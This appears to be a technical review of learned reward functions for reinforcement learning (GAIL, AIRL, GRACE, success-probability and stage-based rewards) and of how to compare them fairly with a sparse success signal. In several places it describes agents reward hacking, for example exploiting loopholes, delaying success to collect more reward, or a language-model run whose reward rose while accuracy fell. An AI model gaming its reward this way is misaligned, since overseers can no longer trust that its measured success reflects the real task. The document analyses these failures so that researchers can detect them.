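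The reward changes as the agent learns. The best possible discriminator is $D = \rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the agent produce the pair. Suppose a certain step next to the ball makes up 10% of the expert's behaviour and 1% of the agent's. $D$ is then 0.91 and the reward is 2.4. When the agent also reaches 10%, $D$ falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69, although the step is as useful as before. Once the agent matches the expert everywhere, $D$ is 0.5 for every pair, so all pairs get the same reward.

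Fu and colleagues therefore call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) also warns that GAIL's rewards may not correspond to any true reward, though an agent can use them to match the expert's behaviour. A GAIL agent's success rate is thus evidence about the joint training of agent and discriminator, which doesn't produce a finished reward function that an experimenter could give to a new PPO agent.

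GAIL copied experts well when Ho and Ermon tested it on nine control tasks. On the simulated robots, apart from a simple reaching task, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. It needed about as much experience as TRPO had needed to train the experts on the true rewards. Those rewards were also dense, so the results don't show how GAIL would compare with training on a yes-or-no signal.

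*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues, changes the discriminator so that a usable reward remains at the end:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's probability of taking the action, which the algorithm already knows, so only $f$ must be learned. The agent's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a,s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The second term rewards improbable actions, which keeps the policy from settling on particular actions too early. When the agent matches the expert, $D$ is again 0.5, but $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities and still distinguishes good actions from bad.

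The two rewards also differ in sign:

| $D$ | GAIL reward | AIRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

GAIL's reward in this form is always positive, so an agent can earn more by delaying success when success ends the episode. If the discriminator gives $D = 0.1$ to waiting beside the ball, 90 steps of waiting earn about 9.5 without discounting, while a finishing move with $D = 0.9$ earns 2.3 once. AIRL's reward penalizes the same waiting.

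To separate the true reward from shaping, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms in $h$ have the form of potential-based shaping. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the optimal value function $V^*$ plus a constant. AIRL therefore learns both a reward and a shaping potential.

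If the true reward is sparse, such as 1 at the ball and 0 elsewhere, a perfectly recovered $g$ is also flat everywhere except at the ball, and all the graded feedback is in $h$. A new PPO agent trained only on $g$ therefore faces the original exploration problem. Training it on all of $f$ includes the graded feedback, but that feedback is specific to the environment in which AIRL learned it.

If the unknown constant is positive, it can also do harm by rewarding the agent for delaying success, as the distance score did in the red ball program. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a reward of 1 at the ball, a constant above about 0.001 per step is enough to make delay worthwhile.

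Fu and colleagues also used TRPO. AIRL did about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same, and much better when they learned the reward in one environment and trained a new agent in another with different dynamics. The second test is closer to a replacement test in the sense used here, because the reward was fixed before the new agent started training.

### Reward programs: the GRACE procedure

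GRACE keeps the idea of a discriminator but stores the reward as Python code. Gradient descent cannot adjust a program, so Sapora and colleagues used evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes changes and programs are selected by score.

The procedure starts with a positive set of states from expert trajectories and a negative set from a policy that acts at random. For each BabyAI level, Sapora and colleagues collected about 500 trajectories of each kind, used at most 16 for the search, and kept the rest for testing. The language model is given sample trajectories and writes an initial population of reward functions that each take a state and return a number. It can also clean the data by moving expert states that don't solve the task to the negative set. In the experiments, it had no description of the environment and no access to its source code.

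Each program then gets a *fitness* score based on AIRL's loss:

$$\text{fitness}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{\exp r(s)}{\exp r(s) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The search picks parent programs at random, with better odds for fitter ones. For each parent, the language model receives the source code and a sample of states that the program scored badly, along with those scores. It then writes a corrected version. The model can also write a debugging function, whose output appears in later prompts. The fittest programs from the old and new populations survive. With a population of 20 and 100 generations, a search takes about 2,000 calls to the language model.

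For example, an early version of the red ball program mapped some colour names to the wrong codes, and the model fixed these after it was given states that the program had misclassified. The same process replaced "next to the target" with "facing the target", which removed the false positive described earlier.

In an optional third phase, PPO trains an agent on the best program so far for a limited number of steps. The search then adds the agent's trajectories to the negative set and starts again. This can expose loopholes, because if the agent has learned to collect reward without doing the task, its trajectories become negative examples of that behavior. Sapora and colleagues ran this phase ten times on simulated robots, changing the reward only when its fitness on the new data was low. They never ran it on BabyAI, because the first search was enough to separate the two sets.

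The third phase shares a drawback with GAIL. Once the agent starts to succeed, its successes enter the data as negatives. A program that takes only the state as input has to give the expert's success and the agent's success the same score, so it can no longer separate positives from negatives perfectly.

The fitness formula does not favour a dense reward. Suppose the policy chose its action with probability 0.25 in a random state next to the ball. The term for that state is −2.03 if the program gives it 0.5, as the distance score does, and −0.03 if the program gives it −5. A program that returned 100 on success and −5 everywhere else would have almost perfect fitness, but it would help PPO find the ball no more than the oracle does. The distance term in the red ball program must have come from what the language model had learned about reward design in training, or from its prompts.

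Sapora and colleagues also ask the language model directly for a dense reward. If a program separates the data well but an agent trained on it does badly, they give the model full expert trajectories with the reward at each step and ask it to rewrite the program so that the reward rises steadily along them. On OpenTwoDoors, where the agent has to open two doors in a given order, this made PPO learn faster and reach a higher success rate. But someone has to notice that the agent does badly. If they judge this by true success, the oracle has influenced the choice of reward, even though the fitness used none of its labels.

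The paper reports a fitness of 1.0 on all BabyAI levels. This figure is a ranking accuracy, meaning that every expert state scored higher than every negative state. The fitness formula itself cannot produce 1.0, because both of its terms are at most 0. Eight expert trajectories per level were enough to reach this accuracy.

Perfect accuracy against random behaviour is weak evidence that a reward is correct, because random agents rarely come close to solving a task in the wrong way. On OpenTwoDoors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order of the doors. On SortColors, where the agent has to swap two balls between rooms, some programs checked only that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls, not where it dropped them. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors, but this requires someone to know which example is missing.

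### Rewards learned from rankings

A reward can also be learned from the order of whole trajectories. A person can supply the order, or the sparse reward can. *Self-supervised online reward shaping* (SORS), which Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, takes the second route. It stores the agent's trajectories, draws pairs of them, and uses the sparse reward to decide which one is better. A neural network that scores individual steps then learns to predict the winner:

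$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_i)}{\exp R(\tau_i) + \exp R(\tau_j)}$$

$R(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of the network's scores along the trajectory. If two trajectories' sums differ by 2, the predicted probability that the one with the higher sum is preferred is 0.88. The agent trains only on the network's scores, while the sparse reward is still used to label new trajectories. Memarian and colleagues considered using the learned score as a potential instead, but rejected this because a learner can unlearn a potential's effect over time.

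They prove that two rewards that rank all trajectories in the same order have the same optimal policies if the environment is deterministic. This doesn't always hold when outcomes involve chance, because the ranking omits how much better one trajectory is than another. Suppose one reward assigns three outcomes the values 0, 1 and 3, and another assigns them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gets the middle outcome earns 1 under the first reward and 2 under the second. A policy that gets the best and worst outcomes equally often averages 1.5 under both, so it is the better policy under the first reward and the worse one under the second.

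For a yes-or-no oracle, the theorem rules out any dense reward. The theorem's definition covers trajectories of every length, including single steps. All steps without success tie at 0 under the oracle, so the learned reward must give them all the same value. Two such steps in a row must also tie with one, so that value must be 0. If only complete episodes have to keep their order, the learned reward can vary from step to step, but every failed episode must still have the same total. Any useful difference between failed episodes must then come from the network fitting the order imperfectly.

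The 2021 experiments avoided this difficulty because their sparse reward could take many values, not just yes or no, so two trajectories rarely tied. Memarian and colleagues took six simulated walking, running and swimming tasks, added up the usual dense reward over 20 steps, and gave the agent the total all at once. They used soft actor-critic, not PPO, for a million steps with five random seeds per setting. Agents trained with SORS learned faster than those trained on the delayed reward on all six tasks, and did about as well as those trained on the original dense reward on all but HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. On the swimming task, SORS produced a better final policy than the original dense reward. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.

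The result shows that a network can compensate for a 20-step delay in reward. It is still unclear whether a ranking can help an agent whose attempts have all failed, since those attempts are tied.

### Predicting success from the episode so far

With a yes-or-no outcome, an obvious dense score for each step is the probability that the episode will end in success. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define it as

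$$p_t = P(S = 1 \mid o_0, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

where $S$ is the final outcome and $o_0$ to $o_t$ are the observations so far. On average, the next value equals the present one: $\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid o_0, \ldots, o_t] = p_t$. If a robot arm has a 60% chance of success before a grasp, and the grasp works three times in four, the chance might rise to 80% after a good grasp and drop to 0 after a bad one, which averages 60%.

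Because of this property, the model can learn the score by bootstrapping. At the last step, the training target is the true outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. At every earlier step, the target is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes for the next step. Information about the outcome thus spreads backwards through the episode without any labels for the intermediate steps.

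The simpler alternative to bootstrapping is to label every step of an episode with its final outcome. Both targets have the same average, but outcome labels are noisier, since a good grasp gets a 0 if the episode later fails. Wu and colleagues compared the two on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Bootstrapped scores rose much more consistently along expert demonstrations, with a rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.37 for scores learned from outcome labels. The scores learned from outcome labels predicted final outcomes slightly better, with a squared error of 0.04 against 0.06.

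The raw probability is never negative, so an agent could collect reward by prolonging an episode. Wu and colleagues therefore subtract 1, which turns the reward into a penalty for the predicted chance of failure and discourages delay. But in tasks where failure ends the episode, an agent with little chance of success could then lose less by failing at once than by trying for another hundred steps.

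The probability is relative to the policy that produced the training episodes. If an early policy gets stuck behind a box in 95% of the episodes where it goes that way, the score behind the box is 0.05. The reward then steers a later agent away from that route, even if it is the shortest and the agent could easily walk round the box. In the LIBERO experiments, the reward model learned from 1,600 episodes of a robot policy called π0, so it estimated π0's chance of success, but it was used to train a different policy, π0.5. Wu and colleagues also gave partial credit to failed episodes that resembled successful ones, which makes the score less strictly a probability.

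To keep scores from becoming outdated, they retrain the reward model on new episodes as the policy changes. They tested this on a real robot arm with two tasks, using an offline algorithm called implicit Q-learning. One version of the reward model learned from 50 episodes, guided a round of policy training, and then learned from 50 episodes of the improved policy before a second round. The other learned once from the same total number of episodes. On picking a carrot from a moving conveyor, the policy succeeded in 42 of 50 trials with the updated reward and 36 with the other. On placing a shuttlecock, it succeeded in 43 and 39. The initial policies had succeeded 32 times on the carrot task and 30 times on the shuttlecock task. The updated reward did better on both tasks, as expected, but gaps of six and four trials could be chance.

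PPO's critic predicts the same success probability when it learns from an undiscounted yes-or-no reward. Wu and colleagues therefore ran PPO with each reward on one group of LIBERO tasks, for 1,280 episodes and with a single random seed. The policy improved throughout training with the success-probability reward, but improved little and eventually got worse with the yes-or-no reward.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of a learned reward with a success signal under PPO, but the two agents did not have the same information. The reward model was first trained on 1,600 labelled episodes across LIBERO's 40 tasks, whereas the critic learned only from the training episodes. The result may therefore be due to the extra labels as much as to the dense reward.

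### Rewards from task stages

Mu, Liu and Su (2024) designed *DrS* to learn a reward once and reuse it on new objects. GAIL's discriminator cannot be reused this way because it can no longer tell the agent's behavior from the demonstrations once the agent imitates them well. DrS trains its discriminators to separate successful trajectories from failed ones, as success visitation matching also does. The discriminators still have failures to train on however good the agent becomes, because a replay buffer keeps the old ones.

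For longer tasks, DrS also needs *stage indicators*, which are yes-or-no checks of how far the agent has got. In the pick-and-place task they check whether the gripper holds the object, whether the object is near its goal, and whether everything has stopped moving. Each stage $k$ has its own discriminator $f_k$, which separates trajectories that got past the stage from those that did not. The reward for arriving in a state $s'$ at stage $k$ is

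$$R(s') = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh f_k(s')$$

Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the reward lies between 0.67 and 1.33 at stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 at stage 2. States in a later stage therefore always get a higher reward than states in an earlier one, and the discriminator only affects the ranking of states within a stage.

Mu and colleagues learned rewards on one set of simulated objects, then used them to train new agents on another set, with soft actor-critic and five random seeds. The rewards were learned on 74 objects and reused on 1,600 in pick-and-place, learned on 10 taps and reused on 50, and learned on 4 cabinet doors and reused on 6. In all three task families, the learned reward beat using the stage number $k$ alone as the reward, which had limited success within the training budget. In pick-and-place and tap-turning, it did about as well as the benchmark's hand-written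 dense reward. For the cabinet doors, the hand-written reward takes more than 100 lines of code, whereas DrS needs only two stage checks.

These results provide little evidence about whether agents can learn without an oracle, because the reward includes the stage number. The new agents therefore still depended on ground-truth checks at every step, including the check for success. They also received credit for a grasp, which a success oracle doesn't provide. When Mu and colleagues reduced pick-and-place to a single stage, so that the discriminator learned only from success and failure, the resulting reward failed to train new agents.

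## What a fair comparison must hold equal

### One program, two rewards

The simplest fair test is to train two agents with the same PPO program and change only the reward function. Both agents then have the same network, starting policy, PPO settings and number of environment steps, so any difference in their success rates comes from the reward or from chance.

*Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) ran PPO this way on a simulated robot arm, in scenes its system had reconstructed from photographs. The four tasks were to put a banana on a box, stack two boxes, move a marker, and move a box from an upturned bowl to a target. The dense reward rose in stages as the arm approached the object, grasped it, lifted it, carried it and released it. The sparse reward was 1 if the task was complete at the last step and 0 otherwise. Chopra and colleagues wrote the dense reward by hand, but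 a learned one could replace it in the same protocol.

After about three million steps of training, neither agent completed any task in 128 test episodes. The agent with the dense reward learned to reach the object in all four tasks, and it lifted the banana in 119 of the 128 episodes. The agent with the sparse reward never reached an object from the ordinary starting positions. Both agents had a true success rate of 0%, but that tie is not evidence that the dense reward matches the sparse one. GoToRedBall has the opposite problem, because PPO already succeeds every time with the sparse reward. To separate two rewards, a task must be hard enough that some agents fail and easy enough that some succeed within the training budget.

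The agents also shared their starting positions. In 40% of training episodes, the arm began partway through the task, for example already holding the object, and the grasp for these starts came from 16 expert runs. If only one agent had been given these starts, its first success would have been much easier to reach. The starting policy must also be equal, because an agent that begins with a policy copied from demonstrations has an advantage unrelated to its reward.

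The experimenter has to score both agents by true success, since returns under different rewards are not comparable and either agent may be reward hacking. In *What Broke & Why*, a book on training language models, Verma (2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Both agents must also be judged by the same definition of success. Chopra and colleagues required the object to be at its goal, released and almost still for the final second. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on a reward from a video-language model, counts an episode as successful if the success condition holds at any moment. Either definition is reasonable, but the sparse reward should use the same one as the test, so that the oracle's agent is trained on the task it is tested on.

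### When equal settings are not equal

Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change which policies are best, but it can change how well PPO learns. Suppose success is worth 1 under the oracle and 100 under the learned reward, as in the red ball program. The critic's outputs start near 0, so its first errors and gradients are about 100 times larger under the learned reward. If the critic and the policy share layers and the program caps the size of the combined gradient, the critic's part can take up nearly all of the cap and leave the policy almost unchanged. A separate critic avoids this, but its predictions must still move 100 times as far to become accurate. Advantages 100 times larger can also make the entropy bonus negligible, unless the program rescales them.

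Many PPO programs divide each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that reward scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated walking and hopping tasks. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) tested the running-sum version with a simpler policy-gradient method. The scaling helped when the critic had 1 or 10 training steps per round, but made no significant difference with 100. Reward scale thus seems to matter mostly because it affects how hard the critic is to train.

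Normalising both rewards removes most of the difference in scale, but it can turn the first success under a sparse reward into a very large reward. Until that success the running sum is 0, so the divisor can become very small. Some programs cap the normalised reward, and the first success is then worth the value of the cap rather than a value the experimenter chose for it.

The discount factor, like scale, can favour one agent. In the banana task, an episode lasted 281 steps and both agents used a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, so a success reward at the last step was worth only about 6% of its value when seen from the first step. The discount hardly affected the dense reward, which gave immediate feedback. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the success reward would have kept about 76% of its value. The sparse agent might still have failed, but a researcher has to test the higher discount before claiming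 that a sparse reward fails.

Equal tuning effort is therefore a better standard than equal settings. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend testing at least the same number of settings for every method. In their example, a deep Q-learning agent looked much worse than a new method on a lunar-landing task until they retuned the Q-learning agent for that task. They also warn of a "designer's curse", in which researchers know their own method far better than the baseline and so tune it better. In this comparison the baseline is usually the sparse reward. A researcher who spends months getting PPO to work with a learned reward, then reruns the final program with the oracle's reward, has tuned the program only for the learned reward.

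### What the learned reward used up

Learning curves usually count environment steps from the start of PPO training, although building the reward may already have taken demonstrations, labels, language model calls and practice episodes. A fair comparison must count each of these separately, because a method can need little of one and a lot of another. GAIL, for example, can learn from 200 expert steps taken from four trajectories, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports that GAIL needs up to 25 million environment steps, or about 10 million when PPO replaces the older trust-region method.

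Practice is the easiest resource to compare. If a researcher runs PPO five times for a million steps each to test versions of a reward, and then trains the final agent for ten million steps, the learned reward has used 15 million steps, and its learning curve should start at five million. Researchers should count steps rather than episodes, as Patterson and colleagues recommend. An agent that stays beside the red ball for 100 steps gets ten times as much experience per episode as one that finishes in 10.

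A difference in labels is harder to offset, but the agent trained with the oracle's yes-or-no reward can often use the same data in another form. In Wu and colleagues' PPO comparison, for example, the labelled episodes used to train the success-probability reward could also have been used to pre-train that agent's critic. This would have separated the effect of the extra labels from that of the dense reward.

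### How the oracle gets back in

In a replacement test, the agent trains without the oracle, but the researcher still has it and can let it influence the result in several ways.

A fair comparison must use the same rule for every method to choose which saved copy of the policy, or *checkpoint*, to report. Suppose an agent trained on a learned reward reaches 80% true success after three million steps, then finds a loophole in the reward and drops to 20% by ten million. Reporting the best checkpoint gives 80% and hides the reward hacking, even though an engineer without an oracle wouldn't have known to stop at three million steps.

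*Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) tested imitation methods with and without using the true reward to decide when to stop training. Without it, results for the two adversarial methods varied widely. The learned reward may be a poor substitute. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024), the learned return on three simulated robots rose and then fell during training, but the true return did not. The reward model kept changing, so scores from early and late in training were not comparable. A corrected measure, the relative return, tracked true performance much better.

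Choosing a checkpoint by true success also inflates its score on the tests used to choose it. Chopra and colleagues tested each agent on 16 episodes every 100,000 steps, or about 30 tests and 480 success checks per run. An agent with a constant true success rate of 50% would score about 75% on the best of 30 such tests by luck. They avoided this error by retesting the chosen checkpoint on 128 new episodes. They broke ties by picking the checkpoint with the higher dense return. Since success stayed at 0 in every test, every checkpoint was chosen by dense return, including those of the agent trained on the sparse reward.

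A learned-reward method can also use the oracle during tuning. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) gave each imitation algorithm the same budget of 20 trials, which is fair between algorithms, but picked the best settings by the return in evaluation episodes, which someone with only demonstrations couldn't have done. One compromise is to tune on a few tasks where the oracle is available, then compare methods on other tasks with those settings fixed. Patterson and colleagues note that researchers have done this with Atari, where the suggestion was to tune on five of 57 games.

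The success signal can influence training most directly through revisions to the reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model writes a reward function, PPO trains on it for a short trial run, and the program measures the agent's true success rate. If the rate is too low, the language model receives it with a diagnosis of the failure and writes a new version. The success signal therefore affects which reward PPO trains on, even though PPO never receives the signal itself as a reward. This may be a very efficient use of an oracle, since a few hundred checks can replace a hundred thousand, but it isn't evidence that the oracle was unnecessary.

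*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) tries to remove this dependence by having the system derive its own performance measures from a task description. SOLE-R1 meets the stricter condition required for a replacement test. It uses ground-truth success signals only for evaluation and logging, and gives neither the policy nor the reward model access to them.

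### When the ending gives away the goal

An agent can also learn about success from when an episode ends. BabyAI episodes end when the simulator signals that the agent has carried out its instruction (*Better, Faster, Stronger*, 2026). Suppose an agent on the red ball level gets a reward of −1 at every step. This reward contains no information about the ball, but the penalties stop when the agent reaches the ball and the episode ends, so the best policy is to get there as fast as possible.

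In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) trained agents with PPO in MiniGrid, the set of grid worlds on which BabyAI is built, and fixed GAIL's discriminator at 0.5 for every state and action. With the reward $\log D$, the agent therefore received −0.69 at every step. It still learned to complete the task in the simpler environments, without any demonstrations. A researcher who had trained the discriminator normally and seen the same success rate might have attributed it to the learned reward.

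The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning algorithms, calls environments with variable-length episodes "harmful" for evaluating these algorithms. It recommends testing only with a *fixed horizon*, where every episode lasts the same number of steps. The main reason is that termination conditions, which people design by hand for each environment, contain information about the reward. In the popular test environments MountainCar and CartPole, an algorithm can solve the task by learning only the sign of the reward. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or a preference-based reward in an environment with variable-length episodes.

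The documentation allows some exceptions if the researcher discloses them. For example, when a robot's task is to solve a Rubik's cube and an episode ends only if the robot falls over, the ending helps a little but leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved. The red ball level does not qualify because achieving its goal ends the episode.

The leak is easy to miss because tasks in the same benchmark can end differently. In *AnyBody* (2025), a collection of robot-arm tasks, the pushing task stops as soon as the object enters the goal area, but the reaching task always runs for a fixed time. The reaching task was designed this way because an arm that reaches its target is often still moving and is difficult to stop instantly.

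Fixing the episode length means fewer attempts. An agent that finds the ball at step 10 spends the next 90 steps with nothing left to achieve, so ten million steps contain 100,000 episodes instead of up to a million. The experimenter must also decide how the sparse reward works after success. Giving it once, at the first success or at the final step, keeps it close to the original task. Giving it at every step after success would reward finishing early and staying put. Both agents need the same fixed length, even though ending an episode at success would reveal nothing new to the oracle's agent. Otherwise the oracle's agent gets more attempts from the same number of steps.

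### Rewards that favour staying or quitting

GAIL's positive reward and the bare distance score both give the agent an incentive to delay success, which is called *survival bias*. With the reward $1/(1+d)$, an agent that waits one tile from the ball for 100 steps collects 50. This is more than a success bonus of 1 and less than a bonus of 100, but even with the larger bonus, the agent gains by waiting if it can time its finish to collect both.

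Adding a constant to the reward can therefore change whether the agent benefits from waiting, even though the constant has nothing to do with the task. If we subtract 1 from the same distance score, waiting beside the ball gives a reward of -0.5 per step, so the agent does best by finishing quickly. If every episode instead lasts 100 steps and rewards are not discounted, subtracting 1 lowers every policy's return by 100 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Many methods learn a reward only up to an unknown constant, which is a second reason to fix the episode length.

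Survival bias doesn't require a badly trained reward. Jena and colleagues consider a perfect discriminator that gives $R$ whenever the agent acts like the expert and 0 otherwise. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and receive $R$. Or it can take a wrong step for 0, step back towards the goal for $R$, and repeat this forever. With no time limit, the second choice is worth

$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \cdots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

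which exceeds $R$ for any $\gamma$ above about 0.62. With $\gamma = 0.99$, looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

A reward that is always negative has the opposite fault, *termination bias*: the agent does best by ending the episode as quickly as possible. The agent looks competent if success is the only way to end an episode, but not if it can also end one by stepping into lava. If the discriminator outputs roughly 0.5 everywhere, as it might early in training, dying after three steps gives a total reward of −2.1, while reaching the goal after 15 gives −10.4. A well-trained discriminator could make reaching the goal the better option by penalizing expert-like steps much less, but by then the agent may have settled on stepping into lava.

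*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* measured the effect of the bias alone on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright. The discriminator was untrained and its output was fixed at 0.5, so the positive form of the reward gave the agent 0.69 for every step before it fell. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent that had copied the demonstrations directly.

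The paper corrects this by also learning a reward for the time after an episode ends. It treats a finished episode as continuing forever in an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave, and adds this state to both the expert's data and the agent's, so the discriminator learns how expert-like it is to have finished. If the reward in this state is 0.69 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, finishing is worth about 68 in future reward, whereas waiting forever for 0.1 per step is worth 10. On two simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, agents trained with the uncorrected positive reward failed completely, while those trained with the corrected version quickly learned to imitate the expert.

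The leak remains after the correction, which, according to the imitation documentation, only lets different algorithms exploit the ending equally well. Jena and colleagues add that every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so the reward there can't distinguish success from failure. In one of their tasks, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, even if the red one is still closed. An agent that goes straight to the blue door gets the same absorbing reward as the expert. In their PPO experiments, the corrected method settled on poor policies in environments with several endings and learned more slowly in general. It also requires access to the environment's code, which researchers don't always have.

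Jena and colleagues prefer a reward that can be positive or negative, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which AIRL also uses. It did about as well as existing methods when episodes could end only in success and better when they could end in other ways, though the results were averaged over only three seeds. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* had already criticised this form because the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert early in training, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode early. The argument for this reward assumes that the discriminator is always right, which is least true at the start of training. With a fixed horizon, the agent can neither shorten nor prolong the episode, so the disagreement matters much less.

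A small test can reveal these biases before a large comparison begins. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) provides simple diagnostic tasks that each check for one fault. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, have the same three states. The agent can move between the first two until time runs out or enter the third, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep the episode going in EarlyTerm+ and end it in EarlyTerm−.

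Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on both tasks, with 15 seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. In a comparison where episodes end on success, the choice of software library could therefore have decided the winner.

Other DERAIL tasks check for faults that matter here. In RiskyPath, a safe route earns 1, and a shortcut earns 1 or −100 with equal probability, for an average of −49.5. A method that assumes the expert controls every outcome may learn to prefer the shortcut. In Branching, the agent must choose correctly between two options ten times in a row, which a random policy does about once in a thousand attempts. Rewards learned from comparisons of the agent's own attempts did worse on this task than methods that learn from demonstrations, because the agent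 first had to find the path by itself.

### The arms of a full study

Two agents are enough to show a difference but not to explain it. A full study needs six *arms*, or training conditions:

| Arm | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Success oracle alone | Sets the success rate and learning speed to match |
| Learned reward alone | Tests replacement |
| Oracle and learned reward together | Tests addition |
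| Hand-written dense reward | Shows what PPO can do with good guidance |
| Imitation from the same demonstrations | Shows whether the reward and PPO add anything to the data |
| Random or constant reward | Shows how much success needs no learned information |

The hand-written reward helps explain why PPO failed with the learned reward. If PPO also fails with the hand-written reward, the task may be too long or the budget too small, as in the Support2Sim runs. If it succeeds, the learned reward is the likely problem.

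An imitation baseline can show whether the tasks need a reward at all. On the same four tasks where both PPO agents scored 0%, Chopra and colleagues trained policies to copy 3,000 scripted demonstrations per task, and the policies succeeded in 91% of episodes on average. The comparison isn't controlled, since the PPO agents had no demonstrations of that kind and moved the arm through different commands, but it does show how well a policy can do with demonstrations and no reward. The imitation baseline also needs proper tuning. The 91% came from adding noise to the arm's movements in half of the demonstrations, so that the policy learned to recover from small errors. Without the noise, no task had a success rate above 3.1%.

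How strong a baseline copying is depends on the task. In DERAIL it was often nearly optimal, but it did little better than random at tracing a curve or sorting a list of numbers, where most test situations were new.

The random-reward control would have revealed the bias in both the Hopper and MiniGrid results. The random reward should have the same sign and scale as the learned reward, because these produce the bias. Random rewards have also raised some language models' test scores, so the control is useful beyond environments where the end of an episode reveals information about the task.

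### How many training runs

PPO's results depend on random initial network weights, sampled actions and episode layouts. Repeating the training with a different *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, can therefore produce a very different agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote." Testing one trained policy on more episodes doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The error bars in the Support2Sim study, for example, cover 128 test episodes per policy, so they describe only each trained policy's performance. Too few test cases can also make a ranking unreliable. Verma reports one that changed when the test set grew from 36 samples to 500.

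*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) measured how the number of seeds affects the confidence interval around an average score. It ran eight algorithms, most of them based on PPO, on eight simulated control tasks with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Its main results use ten seeds. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

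Such agreement is especially likely when failures are rare but severe. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of deep Q-learning runs on one navigation task did very badly. At that rate, there is about a 60% chance that a set of ten runs includes no such failure. In this case, about 20 runs were enough for accurate intervals and 30 for an accurate average. Patterson and colleagues recommend *bootstrap* intervals as the default. To compute one, researchers repeatedly resample the observed scores with replacement and record how much the average varies.

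Some researchers use the *interquartile mean*, proposed by Agarwal and colleagues in 2021, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs before averaging. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that they also found that several widely cited improvements on an Atari benchmark disappeared or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty. The interquartile mean is useful for combining many tasks, but it can hide the failures that matter when a learned reward replaces an oracle. If 16 of 20 agents always succeed and the other four exploit a loophole and never succeed, the mean success rate is 80% and the interquartile mean is 100%.

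Pairing runs by seed gives more information from the same number of seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives every method the same 50 seeds and computes intervals for the differences between runs with the same seed. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, so that the two agents being compared face the same sequence of rooms. A reward model that draws random numbers also needs its own generator, or it will disturb the pairing.

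A claim that two rewards match needs more evidence than a claim that one is better. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a study with few runs will rarely find one. Suppose two rewards have the same average success rate, and the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With three pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −12.4 to +12.4 points, so the learned reward could be much worse. With ten pairs it is ±3.6 points, and with 30 it is ±1.9. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a gap would still count as a match, say 3 points, and claim a match only if the whole interval lies within it. Ten pairs would fall just short in this example.

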